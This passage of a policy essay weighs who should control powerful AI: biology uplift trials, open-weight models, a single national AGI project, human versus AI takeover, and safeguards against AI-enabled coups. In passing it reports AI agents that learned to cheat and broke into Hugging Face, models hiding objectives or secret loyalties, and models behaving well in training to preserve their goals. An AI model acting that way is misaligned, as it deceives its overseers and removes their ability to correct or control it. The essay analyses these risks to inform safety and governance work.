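So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the researchers would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues therefore also combined the results of all the tasks, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from slightly less likely to 2.6 times as likely. People with AI also got further through the steps of most tasks, even when they didn't finish.

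The results are very different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) reports that novices with AI answered difficult biology questions about four times as accurately as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. Part of the gap between the computer and lab results is due to manual skill, which a chatbot can't easily teach. But the models also often gave wrong advice in the lab trial, according to Homeland Security News Wire's summary of a transcript analysis by the research groups SecureBio and RAND. Better models could remove that obstacle even if novices' manual skills didn't improve.

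The trial tested mid-2025 models, which companies have since replaced with much stronger ones. Its volunteers also didn't have to obtain materials or equip a laboratory in secret, so the trial may understate how hard the work would be for a terrorist. In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute reported less reassuring results from its internal studies, in which novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks (Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*). Hong and colleagues' results are good evidence that chatbots had not given ordinary people a virologist's skills by August 2025, but weak evidence about what chatbots will enable people to do in 2027.

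### The case for many hands

People who want to spread AI widely often fear centralized control of it more than they fear terrorists. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because he thinks AI will increasingly determine what information people see (TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington state). A government that controlled the only AI models could make them praise the ruler or omit a massacre from their answers, and few people might notice.

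Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the machine-learning school fast.ai, made a broader case for openness in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that if building AI required a strict licence, governments and large companies would still have powerful models, without the limits they put on everyone else's versions, and could use them to gain more power. He wanted governments to regulate harmful uses instead, because he saw a general-purpose model as more like a computer than a weapon. He also expected more people to find and fix dangers if more people could study the models.

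Regulating how AI is used works well against fraud, where police can catch the criminal afterwards, but badly against someone who is willing to die or whose first success kills millions. Howard's argument is therefore strongest for models that cannot help much with mass killing, which probably include most of the models people use every day.

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed limiting the harm attackers can do by speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and software that is harder to hack. He gave the example of Switzerland, whose mountains make it hard to conquer and helped its people govern themselves without a strong central ruler. Similarly, if cleaner indoor air prevented most airborne infections, a government would have less reason to monitor everyone who studies biology.

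Bostrom agrees that protective technologies should arrive before the dangerous ones, but notes there may be no adequate protection against some weapons, including nuclear ones. Governments have started to pay for biological defence. Britain, for example, has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. But a vaccine takes months to test and manufacture, and replacing the ventilation in a country's schools and offices takes years. Buterin himself later suggested that the world might have to cut its available computing power by at least 90 per cent for a year or two if AI became too dangerous too quickly.

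### How long does restricting a model help?

Open-weight models limit how long the strongest companies can keep a dangerous ability to themselves. In October 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. A gap remained in September 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its intelligence index, while Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. The points do not convert directly into months, and a general score may not reflect ability in biology.

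If the lag is only a few months, refusing to release a dangerous model only delays its spread. A few months might be enough to repair important software, but not to vaccinate a population. A longer delay would require stopping other developers from releasing such models, including developers in China, which makes several of the best open-weight models. Britain's AI Security Institute also found that safeguards for open-weight models had improved less than those for closed ones.

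Releasing a model's weights lets anyone download it, but it doesn't spread power evenly, because an owner with 100,000 chips can run vastly more copies than a student with one. Open models would still help a court or a newspaper that did not want to depend on an AI supplier allied with the president. Outside researchers can also inspect open models for hidden loyalties, although nobody yet has a reliable way to find them.

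As a compromise between secrecy and open release, a company can sell access to a model while keeping its weights secret. Millions of people can then use the model, but the company can refuse requests, look for suspicious patterns and ban customers. This preserves many of the benefits of wide use, but it also lets a few companies decide what everyone else may do, which LeCun and Howard object to.

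### One national project or several?

Some people want the United States to merge its leading AI companies' work into a single project, as it did with nuclear research in the Second World War. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who also worked on the scenarios of AI-enabled coups, examined the idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.

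A single project would have no Western rivals, so it would have less reason to skimp on safety in order to finish first. This benefit may be small, because regulation could also discourage several competing companies from skimping, and competition sometimes improves safety. For example, companies look for flaws in each other's models, and customers may prefer the safer product.

Merging America's AI projects into one government project could help or hurt it in the race with China. Pooling America's chips might give it a longer lead, which it could use to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own projects, or even try to slow America down by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A government project could also be more bureaucratic, and politicians who had justified it as a way to beat China would find it hard to pause.

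A stolen model would give dangerous abilities to another state or a criminal group. If AI companies merged into one project, it could have the government's best security and fewer systems to defend. It would also be a more valuable target, and if it grew large enough, spies might have more employees to try to recruit than when the companies were separate. Hadshar and Davidson think stealing from one project would be harder but that China would try harder to do it. The difficulty would probably deter weaker thieves, so merging may do more to keep AI from terrorists than from China.

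The clearest drawback of a single project is that it concentrates power. It would have no rivals with the expertise to notice a hidden loyalty in its systems, or whose competition would force it to sell its best systems instead of keeping them. It would probably also work very closely with the president. In 2026 Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and sue because it was a separate company. An engineer who objected inside a government project could resign but couldn't withhold the product.

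Congress could require the project to share its models with private companies or publish its safety tests. Hadshar and Davidson consider such rules weaker than competition, because a powerful enough project could ignore them. They conclude, with great uncertainty, that merging would probably do more harm than good.

Hadshar and Davidson's conclusion depends partly on how likely they think an AI takeover is. They put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10 per cent. Someone who accepts Christiano's even odds, and who also thinks a merger would make a takeover much less likely, could reasonably prefer a single project. But Hadshar and Davidson doubt that a merger would reduce the risk by much, since it might intensify the race with China.

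They also think the number of projects matters less than how well they are designed. In one of their compromises, a central project would train and test the most capable models, then pass slightly weaker versions to several companies to adapt and sell. In another, several projects would continue but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Both would keep dangerous abilities away from the public without leaving one group as the only supplier, though the first would still put the best models in one project.

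### The precedent of the Baruch Plan

Even a well-designed national project would leave other countries with little control. The best-known attempt to put a dangerous technology under international control failed. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for nuclear energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines, and inspect the rest. No state could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, would give them up once the controls were working.

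The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban and destroy the weapons and then agree on controls. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and stop work on its own bomb while the Americans still had theirs. Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviets were building. Neither country trusted the other enough to go first, and in July, while the talks continued, the United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union exploded its first bomb in 1949.

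Less ambitious agreements did better. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Most countries have since promised not to build them under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors check civilian nuclear sites. The treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons for the time being, which was unfair to everyone else but made it much easier for those powers to sign.

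An AI agreement would face Baruch's problem of who goes first, since the leading country would have to give up an advantage before it could be sure that others were not secretly catching up. Training the strongest models takes huge data centres that are hard to hide, which would make checking easier, but finished models would be harder to track than plutonium because they can be copied onto a few disks.

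A coalition of willing countries would not need every rival's consent. On Forethought's podcast, Hadshar discusses a project modelled on Intelsat, the international consortium the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. Its members shared ownership and votes, and the United States initially had the largest share of both. Such a coalition would not end the race with China unless China joined, but it would give citizens of member countries other than the United States some say in what the project did. That could matter a great deal if the first project to build AGI became in effect a world government, a possibility that Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers.

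## Would rule by AI be worse than rule by a few people?

If a single AI project ended up governing the world, either its leaders or its AI systems would be in charge. AI rulers seem more likely to kill everyone, while human rulers seem more likely to make some people suffer on purpose. Judging which is worse therefore requires weighing death against suffering and guessing at the character of rulers who don't exist yet. The comparison assumes that one of these takeovers has happened, so the likelihood of each doesn't matter here.

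### Davidson's case against a human ruler

Tom Davidson, one of the Forethought researchers who described how AI could enable a coup, leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover. He calls his argument in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) a rough research note, and he starts with how people and AI systems get their values.

Selfishness and cruelty often helped people's ancestors survive and have children, so people inherited a tendency towards both. They also learn that lying or bullying can get them what they want. AI models first learn from human writing, which contains plenty of malice, but engineers then reward them for being helpful, harmless and honest. The engineers can watch a model's behaviour, and to some extent its reasoning, far more closely than parents can watch a child. Davidson thought this had made the models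 of early 2025 kinder, more patient and more honest than most people.

A human ruler might also be sadistic or want revenge, and might spend years tormenting old rivals or a hated minority. Davidson sees less reason to expect this of AI, because developers would try not to encourage such traits. AI with goals that make no sense to people might take their land and energy, but it would gain nothing from their pain.

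Davidson also gives a lot of weight to competence. AI that had defeated humanity would have to be extremely capable, so he expects it to avoid disastrous blunders, such as making a threat that leads to war or inventing something like Bostrom's black ball. He admits that a human ruler who followed AI advice could do equally well. But competence helps a ruler's subjects only if the ruler's goals are tolerable for them, and a capable ruler who wanted to kill people would kill more of them than an incompetent one.

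Davidson expected AI training to change as companies ran short of human writing and trained models mostly on programming, research and games that a computer scores automatically. Such training rewards steady progress and efficient use of resources, but does little to reward kindness. AI whose drives came mainly from it might fill the future with things that people would find worthless. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 seem to have learned to cheat because training rewarded it, so the good behaviour of AI models in early 2025 is now weaker evidence about future AI than it was when he wrote.

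### Why the average person is the wrong comparison

Most people would never try to take over the world, and perhaps most AI systems wouldn't either. Davidson therefore compares only the people and AI systems that would try, which could reverse the result.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a score measures how good someone's values would be for everyone else. Human scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a spread (standard deviation) of 1. AI scores have a better mean, 1, but a spread of 3, because people know much less about what future AI will value. Everyone who scores below −1 seizes power when they get the chance, and nobody else does.

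For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, the average score of those below a cut-off $t$ is

$$\mu-\sigma\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{\Phi(z)},\qquad z=\frac{t-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $z$, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of $z$. The table gives the results, with a third row for AI whose values vary much less.

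| | Mean | Spread | Share below −1 | Average of those below −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0 | 1 | 16% | −1.5 |
| AI | 1 | 3 | 25% | −2.8 |
| AI with more predictable values | 1 | 1.2 | 5% | −1.5 |

In this example, AI is better than humans on average, but the AI that seizes power is much worse than the humans who do, because AI values vary much more than human values. If they varied only slightly more, the AI and the humans who seize power would be about equally bad.

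Davidson drew a similar graph and then explained why he doesn't trust it. Whether someone seizes power depends more on their respect for law and other people's freedom than on whether their long-term goals are good. A person with generous plans for the world might seize power to carry them out, while someone with horrible plans might be too law-abiding to try. An AI takeover would show that engineers had failed to make the system accept human control, but they might still have largely succeeded in giving it decent goals.

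If half of the AI systems that seized power had typical AI values and the other half came from below the cut-off, their average would be about −0.9. The average for human usurpers would be worse, at −1.5, if all of them still came from below the cut-off.

Davidson also doubts that AI values vary so widely. He thinks AI and people learn similar concepts, so an AI system would probably pursue something people could recognise. And he suspects the worst humans are worse than the bell curve implies, since a person who would take over the world is likely to be unusually narcissistic, manipulative and callous.

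All of these numbers are invented, and nobody has data to replace them. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger compares what Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, and a median human would each want after further reflection, and finds it hard to choose between them. That supports Davidson's view of the averages, but it doesn't compare AIs and people who have tried to take power.

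### Why many of his readers preferred a human

Davidson's note, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, also appeared on LessWrong, a forum used by many AI safety researchers, and the comments there contain most of the objections to it. Hubinger thought Davidson would be right if alignment turned out to be easy and wrong if it turned out to be hard. He expected alignment to be harder than it looked, because companies would increasingly train models on the results of tasks.

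Another commenter argued that good behaviour in training is weak evidence of a very capable system's goals. If the system understands that it is in training, it will behave well whatever its goals are, because this earns a high score and keeps training from changing those goals. Engineers would then be unable to tell a kind system from a murderous one. In reply to a similar objection, Davidson said Claude would probably stay kind even if it knew it had complete power over someone. One commenter asked for evidence that Claude would become less kind if it wrongly believed it had taken control of the world, and nobody had any. Even if Claude stayed kind in a test of this, the result would be weak evidence of how a far more capable successor would behave.

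AI can also learn a goal that nobody intended. One image classifier meant to recognise tumours partly learned to recognise rulers, because doctors tend to lay a ruler beside a tumour they photograph. Researchers worked out this mistake and could describe it in ordinary words. The commenter who mentioned it expects more complex systems to learn much stranger goals by accident, though he admitted this was only an intuition. If he is right, the AI distribution in the example should stay wide.

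The most important objection for estimating deaths is that a human ruler would want other people to exist. Most human desires beyond food and comfort involve other people. Even a tyrant who wants to be loved or feared needs people to love or fear him. Almost no competent person wants human extinction, whereas an AI system might kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing another goal.

One reader answered that history can't settle this, because every ruler so far has needed other people. Hitler protected his inner circle partly because he could not rule without it. If he could have replaced anyone on Earth with machines he liked better, he might have killed more than 95 per cent of humanity. Some future ruler might also find AI companions funnier and friendlier than people. The commenter who made the objection replied that even this would be far better than extinction, because the survivors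 might one day change the regime.

That reply is strong if the ruler is mortal and his successors have their own ideas, as Stalin's did. It is much weaker if AI keeps carrying out his wishes after he dies. The chance of recovery would then be little better than under AI rulers who kept people alive.

A commenter who favoured human rule also argued that a dictator's cruelty would have limited reach, because even terrible people rarely have strong wishes about places they will never see. Life far from the dictator might therefore be tolerable. But persecuting rulers often care how distant strangers live, as Mao did when he reorganised the lives of farmers, most of whom he never met.

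### Extinction and torment

Some of this disagreement comes from people weighing different harms. An indifferent AI ruler might cause more deaths, while a cruel human ruler might cause more suffering, so the number of deaths alone is not enough to rank them.

The pattern has exceptions. A human ruler might be kind. AI might keep people alive in conditions they would hate, especially if its makers had almost succeeded in giving it good values. A LessWrong commenter suggested that AI trained to be nice might decide that people were best off locked up somewhere safe and drugged into bliss. AI with no interest in people would have no reason to do that, so partial success at alignment might keep everyone alive but make the world miserable.

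In a 2022 LessWrong post, *The Case Against AI Alignment*, Andrew Sauer argued that the danger of torment is a reason not to align AI with human values. People have tortured prisoners, slaves and heretics, and crowds have turned out to watch. Some torturers had a practical aim, such as a confession, but others enjoyed it or thought their victims deserved it. Death has always limited how long a victim could suffer. Sauer fears that AI that faithfully carried out human wishes could remove this limit. He thinks misaligned AI would probably kill everyone, which he considers much better.

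Many people also work to prevent torture, and they have had some success. European courts once used torture routinely to obtain confessions, and reformers got nearly all of them to stop in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. More than 170 states have since joined the UN convention against torture, though many of them still practise it. AI that followed the wishes of humanity as a whole would have to take into account the wishes of people who oppose torture and of its potential victims.

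This answers Sauer fairly well if many people share control of AI. If one person controls it, the reformers' wishes count only if that person shares them. Sauer's argument is therefore much stronger against aligning AI with a single ruler than against alignment in general. Even then, it assumes that human extinction is better than a risk of extreme suffering for some people, and most people would probably disagree.

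### How many rulers would be malevolent?

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann studied the people who would be most dangerous in power. They call people malevolent if they score very high on narcissism, psychopathy, manipulativeness and sadism. Althaus and Baumann think Hitler, Stalin and Mao probably had several of these traits. They also think such people are more likely than others to gain power, because they want it badly and will lie or kill to get it.

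Malevolent people could make up a large share of usurpers even if they are rare in the population. If one person in 100 is malevolent, and malevolent people are ten times as likely as others to seize absolute power when they can, they would make up about 9 per cent of those who seize it. If they were 100 times as likely, they would make up about half.

Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop tests for malevolence that are hard to fake, and want institutions to use them when choosing people for powerful positions. An AI company might, for example, test the few employees who can alter its most capable model. But a skilled liar has good reason to learn how to pass, and whoever ran the tests could use them to exclude rivals. A president who failed the test but won the election would have a better claim to power than the people who tested him.

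Malevolence explains only part of what tyrants have done. Valentino found that leaders mostly killed to achieve an aim or remove a threat. Davidson similarly hopes that a ruler with no rivals and almost unlimited wealth might behave better once he was secure, because he would have less practical reason to hurt anyone. Malevolence is also hard to assess in dead dictators, because historians have to judge their personalities from letters, memoirs and the accounts of people who feared or hated them.

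However, a secure ruler with machines to do the work would also have less practical reason to treat people well. Without practical reasons to harm people or to treat them well, how he treated them would depend on what he wanted, so his character would matter much more than Stalin's did. An indifferent ruler might let people starve, a kind one could end poverty, and a sadist could hurt people freely.

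### Suffering that humans already cause

People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Most are chickens, and most of the chickens live crowded in large sheds. If animal suffering counts, human rule already involves enormous suffering, and rulers who kept today's values might continue it for as long as they held power.

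Rule by AI could end this in a terrible way. AI that killed everyone would have no use for chickens and would presumably stop breeding them. AI that cared about suffering above all else might get rid of people because of what they do to animals. One of Davidson's readers pointed out that this is a problem with giving AI a simple moral code, even one that sounds right.

Factory farming could end under human rule. Hardly anyone eats chicken because they want chickens to suffer, so most people might happily switch if AI helped make equally good meat without animals. People have also changed their minds about cruelty before. Slavery was legal in most of the world for thousands of years, and abolishing it took decades of argument and several wars. A permanent human regime could prevent such changes if it enforced the views its rulers held when they took power, and a ruling AI trained on people's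 present opinions might prevent them too.

AI systems could themselves be victims if they can suffer, but nobody knows whether they can. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or matter morally for another reason. If so, there could be huge numbers of them, since companies can run many copies of one model.

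Human control could be very bad for such systems. An owner could make copies work without rest, delete them or torment them for fun, and a perfectly obedient system would not resist. The systems' own reports would be poor evidence of their condition, because a company could train them to deny suffering whether or not they suffered. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* that the Center for AI Safety has proposed "neutralization", or designing AI so that nobody has grounds to claim that it deserves rights. He objects that trying to remove the relevant traits would damage alignment and make AI and people adversaries, and he would rather not build such systems at all.

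AI rulers would not necessarily treat other AI systems better than human rulers would. A ruling AI might treat the copies that work for it as tools, just as human rulers have often exploited other humans. AI welfare is therefore a reason to limit what any ruler can do, human or AI, but only a weak reason to prefer AI rule.

### The argument over handover

People could also give power to AI deliberately. AI companies quarreled publicly over this possibility in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority over to superintelligent systems once this was safe. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that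 the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Mills also collected remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He also said that people would want to stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions than AI. People who favour handing control to AI compare it to driverless cars. They think that if AI prevents more deaths than people do, insisting on human control is irrational or even wrong.

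In a 25 November post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Amodei called the suggestion that he wanted humans to surrender their free will "absurd". He wrote that supporters of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but thinks people shouldn't give up legitimacy or self-determination even if it is true, and he says the same of government by AI. He separates governing from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where he expects automation to save many lives. He also wants limits on some automation, and wrote that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build its successors without meaningful human supervision.

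A photo caption in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) says that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. This is only partly fair, because he defended his remarks about autonomous weapons. Mowshowitz found the post consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The closest thing to an exception he found was a 2023 company slide, which Amodei had not presented.

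Amodei's argument is about the right to rule, so it would apply even if rule by AI saved lives. Someone who cares only about deaths and suffering could accept everything he says about autocracy and still want to hand power to AI. It may also be hard to give AI the tasks of government without letting it govern. If AI drafts the laws, assesses the evidence and carries out the decisions, the people who formally decide may have little left to do, like the officer who approved a target every 20 seconds.

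Dean Ball of OpenAI worries that humans could hand control to AI without anyone choosing to. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he describes how competition could push human managers aside in his essay *The Silent Consensus*. OpenAI published the essay with a note that the views are his own. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball told students that people in the industry agree on this future because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

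In *Handing over humanity*, the biology writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes finding the same resignation in San Francisco. An employee of a large AI laboratory did not want AI to rule but could see no other outcome, and feared extinction more. Teslo also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who says openly that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that the AI was fully aligned, and when most of humanity would have agreed to let it choose.

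Her question about proof matters a great deal when comparing a handover of power with a takeover. People who hand over power can pick an AI system that seems good, whereas a takeover puts in charge a system that was willing to seize power. In the invented example, a typical AI system scored 1 and an AI usurper −2.8. A carefully chosen AI ruler could therefore be much better than either kind of usurper. But if a dangerous system can behave well until it is in charge, people might choose one that would otherwise have seized power.

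A time limit might reduce this risk. One commenter on Davidson's note proposed an AI guardian with a fixed term, after which people could replace it or end the arrangement. When he asked Claude about the idea, it said it would want extensive checks on its power and would work to make itself unnecessary. A bad guardian would give the same answer as a good one. The proposal works only if the guardian steps down even when it could refuse, and people wouldn't know whether it would do so until the term ended.

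Two researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI also want humans to stay in control, according to Mowshowitz. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, rejected the silent consensus, so Anthropic's staff evidently don't all favour a handover. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on safety at OpenAI, wants people to use AI to monitor other AI, and wants aligned systems to stay far enough ahead that misaligned ones can't endanger the world. He thinks people will soon lose control on the present path. His approach would need a limit on how fast AI improves, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

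Mowshowitz opposes a handover, but he thinks none of the companies has a workable alternative once superintelligence exists. He thinks the alternatives people suggest either involve something worse or are too unstable to last. The only better plan he knows is not to build superintelligence. Teslo told the *New York Times* that some people in the industry would like an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own.

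Stopping the development of superintelligence could also concentrate power. *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a hostile opinion piece in the Harvard Salient about a lecture by Ball, reports that he would consider restricting information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. The writer objects that this would give a monopoly, presumably including Ball's own employer, control over knowledge that everyone else had lost. Ball may not accept that account of his proposal. But any government able to stop everyone else from building superintelligence would need great power over companies and researchers, and it might be tempted to build superintelligence itself.

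## Can those who control AI be kept in check?

Those who control AI can be kept partly in check. Outsiders have begun to examine AI companies from the inside, and some governments can punish those companies. A head of government who controls powerful AI faces much less restraint. The safeguards around older dangerous powers also mostly restrain people below the top.

### Two keys for a missile, one person for a war

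In late 1960, American lawmakers and scientists touring NATO bases in Europe found allied planes loaded with American nuclear bombs. There was little more than one American sentry with a rifle to stop a pilot from taking off without authorisation. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for these weapons. The locks, called permissive action links, keep a bomb from working until somebody enters a code.

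The United States also has a two-person rule, which forbids anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon. To fire a Minuteman missile, two officers have to turn their keys at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both, and normally a second crew at another site has to do the same. This prevents a single officer who goes mad, takes a bribe or misreads a message from starting a war.

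The US president can order a nuclear launch without anyone's agreement. The officers who pass on the order check that it came from him, not whether it is sensible. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force discharged him. The following year, as President Nixon's government was collapsing, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before they carried out any unusual order from the White House, though he had no clear legal right to do so.

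The locks and keys therefore protect the president's control from everyone below him, but they don't constrain the president himself. Security at an AI company could likewise stop thieves and junior staff without constraining the chief executive. Forethought considers senior executives the most serious threat and wants security that constrains them too.

### Emergency powers and who renews them

Many constitutions let a leader suspend normal rules in an emergency, usually with a time limit. The limit does little to restrain a leader who controls whether the powers are renewed. The 1933 law that let Hitler's government legislate alone was due to expire after four years. By then every member of parliament owed his seat to the Nazis, and parliament renewed the law.

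An American national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one over Iran every year since 1979. Congress can end an emergency, but only with a resolution that the president can veto, as Trump did in 2019 when Congress tried to end the emergency he had declared at the Mexican border.

South Korea's rule worked better. Its constitution obliges a president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the assembly. Lawmakers climbed the fences to get in and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. The Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. It credited the quick vote partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their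 orders half-heartedly.

So even a well-designed limit needed time, and human reluctance supplied it. Obedient robots might have cleared the building before anyone could vote.

### Four remedies against an AI-enabled coup

To restore some of that reluctance, Forethought's researchers propose rules for legitimate use, audits for hidden loyalties, wider access to the best AI, and buying from several suppliers.

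AI companies would put the rules in the documents they train their models to follow and in their contracts with governments. AI would refuse to help with a coup, and no one person would command enough military robots to stage one. Orders to a large force would pass through many human officers or need several approvals, perhaps with a court able to veto them. Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could put down a revolt. Under that rule, the troops sent into the Korean assembly would still have been human. But a company can rewrite its own rules, and a government that dislikes a contract can look for another supplier. The rules can also slow a military down in war and block honest work, such as a programmer's search for a software weakness that he wants to repair.

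Hidden loyalties require a different defence, because a secretly loyal system would appear to follow every rule. Forethought wants independent auditors to examine a model's inner workings, its training data and the code behind them. It cites an experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025), who trained a model with a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. The teams that could study the training data succeeded, but a team that could only question the model failed. Companies can also store a digital fingerprint of a finished model in several places, which would reveal later tampering but not a loyalty trained in earlier. An executive could defeat an audit by withholding the data or giving the auditors a clean copy. Even honest audits delay a release, and each auditor could leak the company's secrets.

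Wider access is meant to stop a few people from having far better AI than everyone else. Under Forethought's plan, lawmakers from all the main parties, auditors and company employees would get AI as good at strategy as the president's. Companies would give hacking abilities first to people who defend important systems. Several government bodies would oversee military abilities, which are too dangerous to hand out widely. A president could undo much of this by declaring the best systems secret, especially if his party controlled the legislature. Sharing also makes theft easier, which is a reason to keep dangerous AI in few hands.

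If an army buys its robots from several suppliers, a hidden loyalty in one supplier's robots would not give anyone control of the whole army, and the other robots might resist. But if three drone makers all rely on the same AI model, a hidden loyalty in that model could affect all their drones. In a crisis, a defence ministry could give the whole order to the supplier that can deliver fastest. It could also blacklist a supplier, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. Using several suppliers also means buying some equipment that is worse than the best available and protecting more factories from spies.

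80,000 Hours warns that people in authority might remove such safeguards when they become inconvenient. Forethought admits this, but replies that removing them would often alert other powerful people, who could resist. It also expects many usurpers to be opportunists. A leader might consider a coup only after learning from an unrestricted AI system that seizing power would best serve his aims, and how to hide the attempt, so he may never try if he has no access to such a system.

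That is a good reason to expect safeguards to prevent some coups. They would do less against a determined president with a loyal legislature, who could legally remove them one at a time.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A practical change in 2026 was to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a team from METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish what they find about risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and some details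 of how its models work. METR can object publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*).

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change its conduct, whereas METR can only publish and is there because Anthropic invited it.

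OpenAI's scheme is narrower. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Depending on what each assessment needs, they can see some of what OpenAI's researchers see, including source code and training data. But Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. These details come from Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments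 exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise.

Evaluators working inside a company can catch problems that arise before a model is finished. The attack on Hugging Face happened long before any release, so a test of the final model could not have caught it (Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026)). Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). It has also secured the right to tell the public what limits OpenAI puts on its work.

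Embedded evaluations mainly help against an AI takeover. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is about the danger that AI models covertly subvert their developers in pursuit of goals nobody intended. But if a chief executive had a model trained to secretly serve him, the model would be doing what one of its developers intended. Evaluators who read the training data might still notice, but they would need to be looking for it.

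### The accord and the laws

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. According to the text quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal), each company promises to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all this. The government appoints no auditor and sets no common testing method (*US AI accord*, Business Standard).

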